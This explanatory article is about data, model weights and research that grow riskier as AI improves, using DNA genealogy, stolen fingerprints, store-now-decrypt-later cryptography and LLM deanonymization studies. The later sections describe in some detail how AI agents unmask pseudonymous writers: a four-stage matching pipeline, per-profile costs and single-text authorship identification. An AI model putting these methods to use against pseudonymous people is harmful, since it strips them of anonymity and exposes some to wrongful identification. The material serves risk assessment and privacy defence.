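# Data, model weights and research that grow more dangerous as AI improves: what to keep, delete and protect

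## How harmless material becomes harmful

Retrospective risk is the risk that material collected, leaked or stolen now will enable harm later, as the tools for exploiting it improve. Any record kept long enough for better tools to appear can carry this risk, including a blood sample or a recorded phone call. Artificial intelligence has made the risk more pressing, partly because building and running AI systems produces large stores of sensitive material, and partly because better AI makes old material useful in new ways. The pace of improvement is also hard to plan for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that its contributors disagree about how severe the risks of AI may become, but largely agree that its capabilities are improving faster than many experts anticipated.

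### The Golden State Killer's DNA

The mechanism is older than AI, as a criminal case from California shows. From the 1970s to 1986, one man murdered at least 13 people there and raped dozens more. In the 1990s, laboratories re-tested crime-scene samples with new DNA methods and found that the same man had committed many apparently unconnected crimes. He became known as the Golden State Killer, but the tests could not be used to identify him. *Interpretation of DNA data within the context of UK forensic science* recounts that conventional searches of police DNA databases returned no match.

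Meanwhile, people had begun to test their own DNA as a hobby. Guerrini, Robinson and colleagues (2018), in *Should police have access to genetic genealogy databases?*, put the number of customers at over 12 million by the end of 2017, more than double the number a year earlier. Customers could upload their results to free sites such as GEDmatch, which compares profiles and lists likely relatives.

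Such a search needs DNA, and investigators had nearly run out because every test uses some up. According to *Tracking Down Invisible Killers* (Berghaus, 2026), they spent six months asking other counties for more, but most refused or had none left. They finally found some in Ventura County, where a forensic pathologist named Peter Speth had always prepared two rape kits, one for the police and one to keep. In an interview reported by Good Morning America, Speth said he did this in case somebody destroyed, lost or used up the first kit. The spare kit from a 1980 double murder had been in a freezer, unopened, for 37 years.

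A DNA sample from 1980 held far more information than anyone could read at the time. Police laboratories build profiles from short tandem repeats, places in the genome where a sequence repeats a variable number of times. These distinguish individuals very well but reveal little about distant kinship. Genealogy sites use single-letter differences in DNA at hundreds of thousands of places, enough to find long stretches that two people inherited from a common ancestor. *Single Nucleotide Polymorphisms in Distant Kinship Inference and Forensic Genetic Genealogy* (Becerra-Loaiza, González-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) gives the expected fraction of DNA that two relatives share as r = Σ(1/2)^k, where k is the number of parent-to-child steps between them along one line of descent, and the sum covers all such lines. Second cousins have two lines of six steps, one through each great-grandparent they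 share, so r = 2 × (1/2)^6, or about 3%.

FamilyTreeDNA, a consumer testing company, agreed to make a genealogy file from the kit. Searches turned up third and fourth cousins, and then a second cousin on the site MyHeritage. The team traced the family back to a set of great-grandparents and worked forward through the descendants until six men remained. One was Joseph James DeAngelo, a former police officer. Detectives swabbed his car handle and collected a discarded tissue. DNA from both matched the crime-scene DNA, and police arrested him in April 2018. Steve Kramer, then an FBI attorney on the team, estimates that 43 years of conventional investigation had cost about $10 million without identifying a suspect. The genealogical search, using DNA that had sat unchanged in the freezer, took 63 days and cost $217 in DNA kits and subscription fees.

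The same power can do damage. An earlier genealogical search in the same hunt led investigators to an innocent elderly man in an Oregon nursing home, whose daughter had uploaded her DNA to another site. Guerrini and colleagues note that when police use a site's users to find their relatives, those relatives have not consented and usually don't know about it. *Developments in forensic DNA analysis* cites an estimate that 60% of searches would find a relative, and *Past, Present and Future Perspectives of Forensic Genetics* puts the number of profiles on GEDmatch at about 2 million. Investigators had submitted the killer's profile under a fake name, so the site's checks would not have done much to stop a searcher with worse motives.

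### Three conditions, and how exploitability rises

The kit mattered in 2018 only because three conditions held, and the same three define retrospective risk in general: a copy of the material survives, someone becomes able to exploit it, and the target, meaning whoever or whatever the material could expose or harm, still matters. If the Ventura laboratory had cleared out its freezer, or if DeAngelo had died in the 1990s, there would have been no arrest. A holder who can remove only one of the conditions can therefore still prevent the harm.

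Some stolen data stays useful much longer than other data. In 2015 thieves were found to have taken background-investigation records on 21.5 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal workforce. That September, OPM (2015) announced that the theft included the fingerprints of about 5.6 million of them, up from an earlier estimate of 1.1 million. The agency said federal experts thought the ability to misuse fingerprints was limited "as of now", but that this could change as technology evolved. Fortune (2015) noted that people can easily change a password, but not a fingerprint. Stolen fingerprints therefore stay accurate for as long as their owners live, while a stolen password list loses most of its value once users reset their accounts.

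Exploitability is the condition that holders control least, and it rises in three ways.

- The cost of a known attack can fall: a stalker could always have read ten years of a stranger's forum posts to work out where she lives, but an AI system can do that reading in minutes.
- A new ability can appear: someone who records encrypted traffic today, a practice called store now, decrypt later, may be able to read it once a quantum computer can break the encryption.
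- New data can turn up to combine with the old, as when hobbyists' profiles put a name to DNA that police databases could not match.

Real cases tend to involve more than one of these changes. The California investigators needed both a laboratory that could make a genealogy file from a rape kit and a database to search, and once both existed the method became cheap enough to help clear more than 1,600 cases. The additional data can also be old, if nobody has yet thought of combining it with the original material. The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator, gives the example of Netflix, which in 2006 published the film ratings of 500,000 subscribers in a form it considered anonymous. Researchers used the public film site IMDb to identify the records of known users and uncover their apparent political preferences.

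*Privacy in the Age of AI* (2025) describes AI systems drawing inferences that were previously impossible, in effect creating new personal data from existing datasets. If there were no limit to such inferences, every old record would be a hazard. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) disputes the idea that a model can infer health, sexuality or politics from almost any mundane data, a belief it labels "everything from everything". This scepticism seems logically right to me, whatever the merits of particular studies.

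A better tool can extract only information that is in the material or in other data. Speth's kit contained information about DeAngelo's ancestry from the day it went into the freezer. A table of monthly sales totals doesn't identify any customer, so no future model could identify one from the table alone.

### Why ordinary risk assessment misses it

Organisations assess risk before they collect or share sensitive material. The assessor typically scores an item by what a present-day attacker could do with it. This happens only once, though the item may stay in storage for decades. If a hospital plans to keep a dataset for ten years, the most serious risk may come from an attacker in the tenth year.

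US rules on health data leave room for this mistake. A hospital may share patient records once an expert determines that the risk of anyone identifying a patient is very small. Under guidance from HHS, the US health department, that determination needs no expiry date. Some experts still certify a dataset for only a limited period, based on how they expect computing power and access to other data to change. When the period ends, the expert re-examines future releases, but recipients keep the copies they already have.

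The ICO treats identifiability as a spectrum along which data can move as attacks get easier or other information becomes public. It also asks organisations to test their data against a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person with ordinary resources and a reason to identify people, and to reassess when new attacks or datasets appear. In one of its examples, a public authority answers a researcher's yearly request for statistics about a programme three times and refuses the fourth. The request was the same, but fewer people now took part, a high-profile event had given outsiders a motive to identify them, and media reports had made more background information public.

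Even this approach works poorly for abilities that do not exist yet. Under UK data-protection law, organisations should consider technological developments, but the ICO tells them to disregard purely hypothetical means of identification. A method five years away can look hypothetical until it works. Still, disregarding such methods is defensible, because nobody can score every record against every conceivable tool, and an assessor who tried would end up keeping nothing.

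A single review also misses harm that builds up across several holders. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) describes chains in which each step is lawful and a reviewer looking at that step alone would rightly approve it. Because the harm comes from the sequence, the paper argues that assessment has to continue after collection and cover later uses of the information.

### Material still held and copies already taken

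A holder's options depend on where the copies are. The holder can delete material it still has, encrypt it, move it offline or set stricter rules for access.

Genealogy companies changed their rules on police access after DeAngelo's arrest. FamilyTreeDNA and GEDmatch now let customers choose whether police may search their profiles in violent-crime cases, and MyHeritage has closed its site to police. The companies could do this because the profiles were still on their servers.

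The original holder of a file cannot recall copies that others have stolen or lawfully downloaded, which is why the ICO urges particular care with public release. OPM could not get back the 5.6 million fingerprints stolen from it. It announced a working group, including the FBI and the Departments of Homeland Security and Defense, to study how adversaries might misuse fingerprints now and in future, and promised to inform the people affected if new means of misuse emerged. Deleting OPM's own copies after the theft would not have affected the thief's, though deletion can still prevent a second theft by someone else.

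Holders may also have more copies than they realise. The California investigators spent six months looking for a sample that had existed all along. Similarly, an organisation that believes it has deleted a file may still have a copy in its backups.

### Weights, logs and elicitation

AI has created new things worth stealing, including model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes them as the parameters that define a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different parts of its input. They are stored as files, and anyone with a copy can run and modify the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight. Others keep their weights secret, and a thief who steals them has a working model outside the developer's control.

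An interaction log is a stored record of what a user and an AI system said and did. People tell chatbots things they would not put in a form. KC and colleagues describe a hypothetical cancer survivor who has a right under national law not to declare the old diagnosis to insurers. The survivor tells a chatbot, with its memory feature on, about their fear of the disease returning. Later, the survivor asks it for help with an insurance questionnaire, and it drafts answers that don't mention cancer but do mention regular hospital follow-ups and a health-related career break. The insurer's software then rates the survivor as higher-risk, even though it never had access to the conversation.

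Elicitation means getting more out of a fixed model through better prompts, tools, fine-tuning (a further round of training on selected examples) or more computing time. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) notes that different procedures can expose different fractions of what a model can do. In a harmless experiment from *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), a model called Qwen3.5-27B received very vague requests and asked for the missing details before answering 2% of the time. Adding one prompt that encouraged questions raised this to 47% without changing the weights. The model asked more often but not more efficiently, and improving its efficiency took further training, which anyone with a copy of the weights can also do.

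In the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, observed that giving models more computing power for each problem might overcome earlier limitations. Stolen weights can therefore become more useful years after the theft, as elicitation methods improve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must cover what it could do after malicious fine-tuning, but that nobody yet knows how to estimate this rigorously.

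These decisions fall to AI developers, which hold weights, logs and unpublished research; online platforms, which hold years of posts and private messages; research bodies, which hold records about patients and volunteers; and public agencies, which hold fingerprints and DNA. Most have good reasons to keep what they have. *We are not Future-ready* (2025) reports interviews with 25 AI developers in Europe, one of whom said that whatever users send to a language model is "by definition, good training data", so the logs that would hurt users most are also valuable to the company. Among public agencies' holdings, the US national DNA database contains 1.4 million unidentified crime-scene profiles. Deleting them would spare many relatives a search they never agreed to, but would leave some of those crimes permanently unsolved.

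## Estimating when an asset becomes dangerous

Anyone with good reason to keep sensitive material needs to estimate roughly when it will become dangerous. Cryptographers were the first to state this timing problem precisely, because recorded encrypted traffic is its simplest case. Nobody can read the recording until someone breaks the encryption, and then that person can read all of it.

### Store now, decrypt later

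When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers agree on a secret key by exchanging messages that anyone on the line can see, then encrypt everything else with that key. The exchange is safe because public-key cryptography relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve. One common system, RSA, depends on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given, very large number. Another, elliptic-curve cryptography, uses a different problem.

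An eavesdropper who cannot solve the problem can still record the whole exchange, including the opening messages. If a solution turns up ten years later, the eavesdropper can use it on those messages to recover the key and decrypt the rest, even if the bank has replaced all its systems by then. The mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer would solve both problems. NSA, the US agency that breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. It did not name them or estimate how much they hold.

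The practice of collecting encrypted messages to break later is older than the internet. During the Second World War the US Army collected coded telegrams between Moscow and Soviet offices abroad, and in February 1943 it began trying to break them in the project now known as Venona. Soviet clerks turned words into numbers with a codebook, then added random digits from a one-time pad, a booklet that only the sender and receiver had. No tool can ever break such messages if clerks use each page only once, but in 1942 the makers of the pads printed thousands of pages twice.

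Suppose two messages, p and q, both use the key k. The eavesdropper has p + k and q + k, and subtracting them cancels the key, leaving p − q. The American codebreakers still had to find pairs of messages that shared a key and reconstruct the codebook, which took years. In December 1946 one of them, Meredith Gardner, read part of a 1944 telegram listing scientists who worked on the atomic bomb. In 1949 the decrypted messages helped identify Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed bomb secrets to Moscow and by then had a senior post at Britain's atomic research centre.

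The telegrams were about five years old, but they were worth reading because Fuchs could still do harm. When Moscow learned of the project from its own agents in the late 1940s, it could change its codes but could not get the old telegrams back.

### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, reduced the problem to three lengths of time:

- x is the sensitivity lifetime, or how long disclosure of an item would still cause harm, counted from the day the holder sends it.
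- y is the replacement time, or how long the holder needs to replace the old protection everywhere.
- z is the capability arrival time, or how long it takes until someone can exploit the item at a cost they will pay.

If x + y > z, an eavesdropper who records the traffic will be able to read some of it while it still matters.

To see why, call today year 0, and suppose the holder keeps sending items under the old protection until year y. An item sent in year t stays sensitive until year t + x, and the eavesdropper can read it from year z, so the recording does harm if t + x > z. The item sent in year y is the last to stop being sensitive, so if it is no longer sensitive by year z, none of the earlier ones are either. Setting t = y therefore gives Mosca's inequality, x + y > z.

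The size of the gap also matters. Suppose records stay sensitive for 10 years, replacement takes 3 years and the capability arrives in year 11. Traffic sent between year 1 and the end of replacement in year 3 is still sensitive in year 11, so the eavesdropper gets two years of useful traffic, which is x + y − z. If the capability arrived in year 9, the eavesdropper would get all three years of traffic plus anything recorded in the year before today. Even immediate replacement could not protect that earlier traffic. For a copy already in someone else's hands, y no longer matters, and the copy is at risk if it will stay sensitive for longer than z.

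For digital signatures, which show who sent a message or wrote a piece of software, x is usually close to zero, because a forger in 2040 cannot change what a computer accepted in 2026. The holder mainly needs to finish replacing them before z. But NSA warns that the signatures on firmware, a device's built-in software, may be difficult to update during the device's working life, in which case y lasts until somebody replaces the device.

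### From a date to a probability

Nobody knows z, so it is better to work with a range of dates and a probability for each. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that the capability arrives within 5 years, a 50% chance within 10 and an 80% chance within 15. The probability starts at zero today and rises in a straight line between these points. The remaining 20% is the chance that the capability takes more than 15 years or never arrives.

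F(n) is the chance that the capability arrives within n years. A copied item sent in year t does harm if the capability arrives before year t + x, so its chance of exposure is F(t + x). Suppose x is 10 years and y is 3. A file copied today has a chance of exposure of F(10), or 50%. A file sent at the end of year 3 stays sensitive until year 13. F(n) rises by 6 percentage points a year between years 10 and 15, so that file's chance of exposure, if copied, is F(13) = 50% + 3 × 6% = 68%.

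If the holder sends files at a steady rate, the average chance over the three years is 59%. Because one breakthrough would open every recorded file, a holder with a million of them would probably lose all or none, rather than about 590,000. There is a 50% chance that the capability arrives within 10 years, which would make every file readable while it still matters. There is a 32% chance that it arrives after year 13 or never, in which case no file would be readable while it still matters. The remaining 18% covers partial losses.

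Faster replacement would help only with files the holder has not yet sent. Finishing the replacement in one year instead of three would cut the last file's chance from 68% to 56%, but the chance for the file copied today would stay at 50%.

Halving the arrival times moves the 20%, 50% and 80% points to 2.5, 5 and 7.5 years. The table shows the effect on files with different sensitivity lifetimes.

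| Sensitivity lifetime | Copied today | Sent at end of year 3 | Copied today, times halved | Sent at end of year 3, times halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 8% | 20% | 16% | 50% |
| 5 years | 20% | 38% | 50% | at least 80% |
| 10 years | 50% | 68% | at least 80% | at least 80% |

The ten-year files will now probably be exposed even if the holder hurries. Speed matters much more than before for the two-year files, because the three-year wait adds 34 percentage points to their risk, compared with 12 under the original dates. A holder who learns that z is closer than expected may therefore do most good by moving the short-lived traffic first, even though the long-lived secrets look more alarming. That depends on how much harm each kind of file could do, which these percentages don't measure.

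### The December 2026 findings

For years, governments and businesses preparing for quantum computers have usually taken z to be the date when someone builds a large enough one. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) gave them a reason to reconsider on 5 December 2026, when the two AI companies reported that each, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in cryptographic methods that the internet relies on. The flaws are as old as the methods. The companies say the flaws are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards issued by the US standards agency NIST, which are newer encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers.

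The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government, which acted before the public announcement. On 2 December NSA told the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The same day, the White House cyber office (ONCD) and two security agencies, NSA and CISA, said jointly that the advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography.

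Some early reports confused these findings with papers that Anthropic published on 30 November on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the NSA's call to those papers. Anthropic and OpenAI have since said that the weaknesses are unrelated to the papers. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also treated the two as separate. The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid and said it concerned algorithms now in use, but would not say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

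Outsiders have had to guess at the rest, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects several of their guesses. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one such curve, P-256, was broken, but noted that cryptographers use that word differently from most people. They may call a system broken if an attack takes less work than its designers intended, even if the attack is still far from practical. Nobody has publicly confirmed either account. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, whose internet company Cloudflare received a briefing on the matter, advised organisations to assume that anything using RSA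 or elliptic curves could be at risk.

The new migration dates show how much y can vary. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward the switch of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. Google is aiming for 2029, according to Otto. Purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports a final deadline of 2035 for federal agencies under a June executive order, with high-value systems due to change their key exchange by 2030 and their signatures by 2031. Otto, however, gives 2030 for the whole federal transition.

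Assuming the original probabilities and files that stay sensitive for ten years, an organisation that finishes in mid-2027 leaves its last old-style file with about a 53% chance of exposure. The chance rises to 68% if it finishes at the end of 2029 and to at least 80% if it finishes in 2035.

Encryption fails as soon as any method of breaking it succeeds, so a plan based only on quantum computers leaves out part of the risk. Suppose the 50% chance within 10 years covers quantum computers alone, and there is an independent 20% chance that someone finds a practical mathematical attack in that time. The chance that neither happens is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, so the ten-year file copied today has a 60% chance of exposure, up from 50%. Even if exploiting the undisclosed weaknesses requires a quantum computer, they could shorten z by making a smaller machine sufficient.

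A mathematical attack may also come with much less warning than a quantum computer. Building a quantum computer takes a large team and special hardware, and outsiders can follow at least the published results. Someone who finds an attack that runs on ordinary computers can use it at once without telling anyone. Soghoian, citing Reuters, writes that the NSA has shut down the AI companies' cryptography research and wants to see the findings of any continuing work first. Such rules might keep attacks out of the wrong hands, but they would leave data holders with fewer public signs of how close z is. Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out that laboratories outside the United States also do research.

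There had been one public sign in July, when Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). It describes two attacks that researchers found using the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data once two computers share a key. Neither affected any system in use, but the attack on HAWK is a reminder that replacement schemes can also become vulnerable, each on its own timeline.

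On 3 December, NIST (2026) told organisations to speed up their migration from older encryption. It also said cryptographers urgently need to re-evaluate their projections, given how quickly AI is improving the tools of analysis. Soghoian explains that these projections concern how long the older encryption will remain adequate. NIST plans to bring forward the dates for retiring it.

### Assets without encryption

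Forum posts and leaked research are not encrypted, so anyone with a copy can already read them. The people concerned are protected mostly by the cost of using the material. For such assets, z is the time until that cost falls below what an attacker will pay. One example is the cost of re-identification, which means finding out whom a pseudonymised or anonymous record is about.

If an attack costs C today, the attacker will pay B, and the cost halves every h years, the attack becomes worth paying for after z = h × log₂(C/B) years. Suppose an investigator would charge $6,400 to connect an anonymous account to a real person, and a stalker would pay $100. The cost has to fall by a factor of 64, which takes six halvings. The stalker has to wait six years if the cost halves every year, or three years if it halves every six months. A blackmailer who would pay $1,600 has to wait for only two halvings.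 Because z depends on the attacker, the holder of the file should plan for the one who would pay the most.

Real costs fall less smoothly than the formula assumes. For decades, putting more money and effort into the Golden State Killer's DNA achieved little, but then genealogy sites made it useful within a few years. The formula works best for tasks that people already know how to do and that AI is making cheaper, such as reading through a large archive.

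The replacement time y is also defined differently here, as the time until the holder stops adding to the exposed material, for example by deleting old records or restricting access to new ones. Once anyone has been able to download a file, y no longer matters for that file.

Sensitivity can also fade with age, as it does for stolen passwords. A home address loses much of its value to a stalker when the resident moves. Mosca's inequality is too crude for data like this because it treats an item as fully sensitive until year x and harmless afterwards. Suppose the possible harm from a file falls linearly to zero over ten years. With the original probabilities, there is a 20% chance that the capability arrives in the first five years, when on average 75% of the harm remains, and a 30% chance that it arrives in the next five, when on average 25% remains. The expected harm is 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.3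 × 0.25, or 22.5% of the full amount, compared with 50% if the file stayed fully sensitive for all ten years.

Attackers will also pay less as a file ages. If the cost of the attack halves every year and the file's value to the stalker halves every two years, the gap closes half as fast as it would if the value stayed constant, so the attack becomes worthwhile after twelve years instead of six. If the value falls as fast as the cost, the attack never becomes worthwhile.

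But fingerprints stay sensitive, and some records become more sensitive over time, as when a student who wrote careless posts becomes a judge, or when a new law criminalizes something recorded in an old medical file. Estimating x means forecasting people's lives and politics, and there may be even less evidence for that than for z.

### How far to trust a forecast

Estimates of how fast AI is improving can go out of date within months. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI models can complete alone 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either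 trend predicted.

Such a revision changes z a lot. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could complete 16-minute tasks. Five doublings would raise that to about eight and a half hours, which would take 40 months at the November rate and just under 24 at the February rate. Yet within a year of Sonnet 4.5's release, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt.

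The measure includes only six long tasks, AISI has few human timings for them, and the best models now succeed so often that the test can barely measure their ability. AISI also limits how much text a model may process per task, which keeps results comparable but understates what the models can do. However, the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, and figures from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks.

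AISI cautions that its results do not show when AI will reach any particular threshold, or how it would perform against defended, real-world systems. The caveat about defences matters less for stolen material, because a thief with a copy can try as many times as they like without being noticed.

All of this comes from a short period of very fast progress, and forecasters who have just been surprised may overcorrect. The length of a task also doesn't measure how much an attack would cost. Still, AISI's figures moved towards faster progress each time, and in the December findings mathematical ability did turn into a security problem. A holder who relies on a published forecast should at least repeat the calculation with the arrival times halved.

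Assuming the earliest imaginable date for everything would be a mistake too. Soghoian warns that a rushed change of encryption costs far more than a planned one and can take down important systems. For other assets, underestimating z could lead a hospital to destroy records its patients still need.

Many decisions do not depend on a good forecast. Almost any plausible z is shorter than the lifetime of a fingerprint and longer than the few minutes for which a login code works. For material in between, the holder can start from the risk it will accept. With the original probabilities, a holder who accepts at most a 20% chance of exposure can let someone copy a file today only if the file will be harmless within five years. Halving the arrival times reduces that limit to two and a half years.

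## Personal data and pseudonymous writing

Removing names from a file has never reliably hidden the people in it. In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that 87% of the US population had a unique combination of ZIP code, sex and date of birth. Anyone who had a list of names with those three details, such as a voter roll, could match it against a supposedly anonymous hospital file.

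Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov used a subtler method to match Netflix's film ratings to IMDb. They gave more weight to obscure films, because two people rarely have several of those in common by chance, and accepted a match only if the best candidate scored well above the second best.

Both attacks needed data arranged in columns, but the clues in forum posts are scattered through ordinary text. Somebody who complains about her employer on a forum might mention a city in one post, a conference in another and a rare breed of dog in a third. A skilled investigator could have identified her after some hours of work, but few people would have paid for that. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, argue that this is why pseudonymous accounts stayed largely safe. Their users had practical obscurity, which is privacy that depends only on the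 effort needed to find or connect information.

### Matching accounts to people

Lermen and colleagues tested how much of that protection remains now that large language models (LLMs) can do the reading. For their first experiment, they chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so the researchers knew their real names. They used a model to remove names, links and anything else that directly identified the users. They then gave an AI agent, a model that can search the web and decide what to look up next, a description of each person drawn from their posts. The agent had to find the person's name.

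The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and almost always declined to answer for the rest. Its recall, the share of identifiable people it named correctly, was 67% (226 of 338). Its precision, the share of its answers that were right, was 90% (226 of 251). Low precision is a nuisance for an attacker, but it can be much worse for the people who are wrongly named.

Each profile cost between $1 and $4. The stalker in the earlier example, who would pay $100 to unmask an account, would no longer have to wait to identify people like these. The agent did worse with 36 people who had posted in a Reddit forum about software careers, identifying only nine at the same 90% precision. Many of the 36 had discussed their work in general terms without mentioning an employer or a project.

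For larger tests the team built a system with four stages:

- **Extract:** a model summarises the facts and habits in a person's posts that might identify them.
- **Search:** software finds the most similar summaries in a pool of candidates.
- **Reason:** a model compares the best candidates in detail and picks one or none.
- **Calibrate:** each match gets a confidence score, so that the attacker can throw away the doubtful ones.

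In one test, the system started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News users. At 99% precision, an adapted version of the Netflix method found 0.1% of them, search alone found 4.4%, and the full system found 45.1%, so most of the improvement came from the reasoning. The paper's passage on pool sizes gives 33.0% rather than 45.1% for the same pool and precision, which is still far above the older method. The older method is a weak baseline because it was designed for film ratings, not prose, but it represents what an attacker could have automated before.

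Another test imitated someone who abandons an account and starts again under a new name. The researchers took 5,000 active Reddit users and split each person's history into an earlier and a later part, discarding a year of comments in between so that the system could not match the parts through news events mentioned in both. The system had to find each person's later part among 10,000 candidates, half of them decoys. It linked about a third of the users at 99% precision. A new username therefore gives little protection to someone who keeps writing about the same city, profession and hobbies.

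People who write more are much easier to identify. In a test that split each user's posts by forum and gave the system only their opinions about films, it matched the two halves for 3.1% of users who had one film in common between them and 48.1% of those who had ten or more, at 90% precision.

### Larger pools and missing people

Pool size matters because a real platform has millions of users. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. A line the researchers fitted to their results for all pool sizes, from 10 candidates up, falls by about nine percentage points for each tenfold increase. If that trend continued, the system would still find about 45% of people among a million candidates and 27% among 100 million. Both figures are extrapolations, and 100 million is about a thousand times the largest pool the researchers tested.

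In all these tests the right person was somewhere in the pool. A real attacker will often search for somebody who isn't there, and each such search is another chance to accuse a stranger. Let π be the share of targets who have a match in the pool. Let T be the share of those whom the system names correctly and W the share whom it matches to the wrong person. F is the share of targets without a match for whom it names somebody anyway. Then

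precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

Suppose T is 40%, and W and F are both 1%. If every target has a match, precision is 40/41, or 98%. If only one target in a hundred has a match, precision drops to 29%, and most of the people named are wrongly identified. The attacker can raise precision by accepting only the most confident matches, but this lowers recall.

Lermen and colleagues estimate that a simpler version of their system would still find 9% of the matchable people at 90% precision, even if only one target in 10,000 had a match. This estimate is much weaker evidence than their other results. To reach that precision, the system could wrongly match only about one in a million of the people without a match, and the test included only 5,000 such people, too few to measure so small an error rate.

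The choice of test subjects is a more serious limit. They had put LinkedIn links on their profiles, so they probably reveal more in their posts than people who are hiding their identity. The researchers accept that their recall figures may be too high for typical accounts. They expect the rate of wrong guesses to carry over better, since there is no obvious reason a cautious system would guess on weaker evidence about an ordinary profile. For ethical reasons, they did not try to unmask truly pseudonymous accounts on either site.

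Some of the posts may also have been in the models' training data. Giving the models more computing time to reason improved the results, so memorization cannot explain all of them. It makes no difference to the person the attacker unmasks whether the model relied on memorization or reasoning.

### Interviews that Anthropic released as anonymous

One test did involve people whose names were not already public. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 partly redacted interviews in which its AI asked professionals how they use AI at work. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) examined the 125 interviews with scientists, 24 of which mentioned published work. An ordinary model with web search found the publication for six of those 24. Some were single-author dissertations, which identify the speaker outright. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

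Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on 33 of the scientists. It returned 11 names, and they judged nine correct and two wrong. They checked the matches by hand because no public list of the participants exists.

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) extended the attack to all 1,250 interviews and found 43, or 3.4%, for which repeated runs settled on the same person. The true number could be lower, because runs can agree on the wrong person, or higher, because the search relied mainly on a small model. Still, 3.4% is probably a better guide to the risk for an average participant in a release like this than the 67% from Hacker News. Scientists were easier to identify than other workers because their projects end up in public papers.

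The people identified had reasons to want to stay anonymous. Li notes that some participants criticised colleagues or doubted their own technical skills, and that some described uses of AI that may have broken their institution's rules. Even if AI does not improve, the interviews could become more dangerous, because more participants could be identified as papers that were under review at the time of the interview are published.

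Anthropic replied to Li that participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them to leave out identifying details if they wanted anonymity. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". A spokesperson told Northeastern University that the company follows rigorous procedures where people expect anonymity (*Anthropic's 'anonymous' interviews cracked by professor with an LLM*, 2026). But the AI interviewer had assured the general workers that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. Li asked Anthropic to take the dataset down or hide it, but by 8 January 2026 the company had only clarified the dataset's description.

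Much older releases are open to the same attack. In 2006 the internet company AOL published search histories with numbers in place of names. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, selected 40 histories rich in clues and removed any in which users had searched for their own names. An agent with web access produced ten identities that the researchers could confirm from public evidence. Identifying the person behind a history also links them to any searches it contains about illness, debt or divorce. Some of those searches were harmless after twenty years, but probably not all.

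Ko and colleagues also repeated the Netflix attack, giving each method two slightly inaccurate film ratings and a pool of 1,000 users. GPT-5 found the right person 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the original method and 53% for Claude 4.5. With eight ratings, every method succeeded at least 97% of the time. For data already in columns, AI has improved the attack's convenience more than its accuracy, because the agents needed only plain instructions.

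### Models that recognise a writer

Some models can now identify the writer of a text without searching the web. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted in 2020 to ICML, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. One of the researchers, who had helped to run the conference, carried out this part of the study alone. Given one review and no web access, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer 55% of the time. When it was given a list of possible reviewers, it named the right one 76% of the time on a sample of 2,000.

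The reviews had not changed since 2020. A reviewer who harshly rejected a colleague's paper that year relied on the conference's promise of anonymity, which the conference could keep only while nobody had both the file and a tool like this. Here z, the capability arrival time, was at most six years, and many of the reviewers still work alongside the people they judged.

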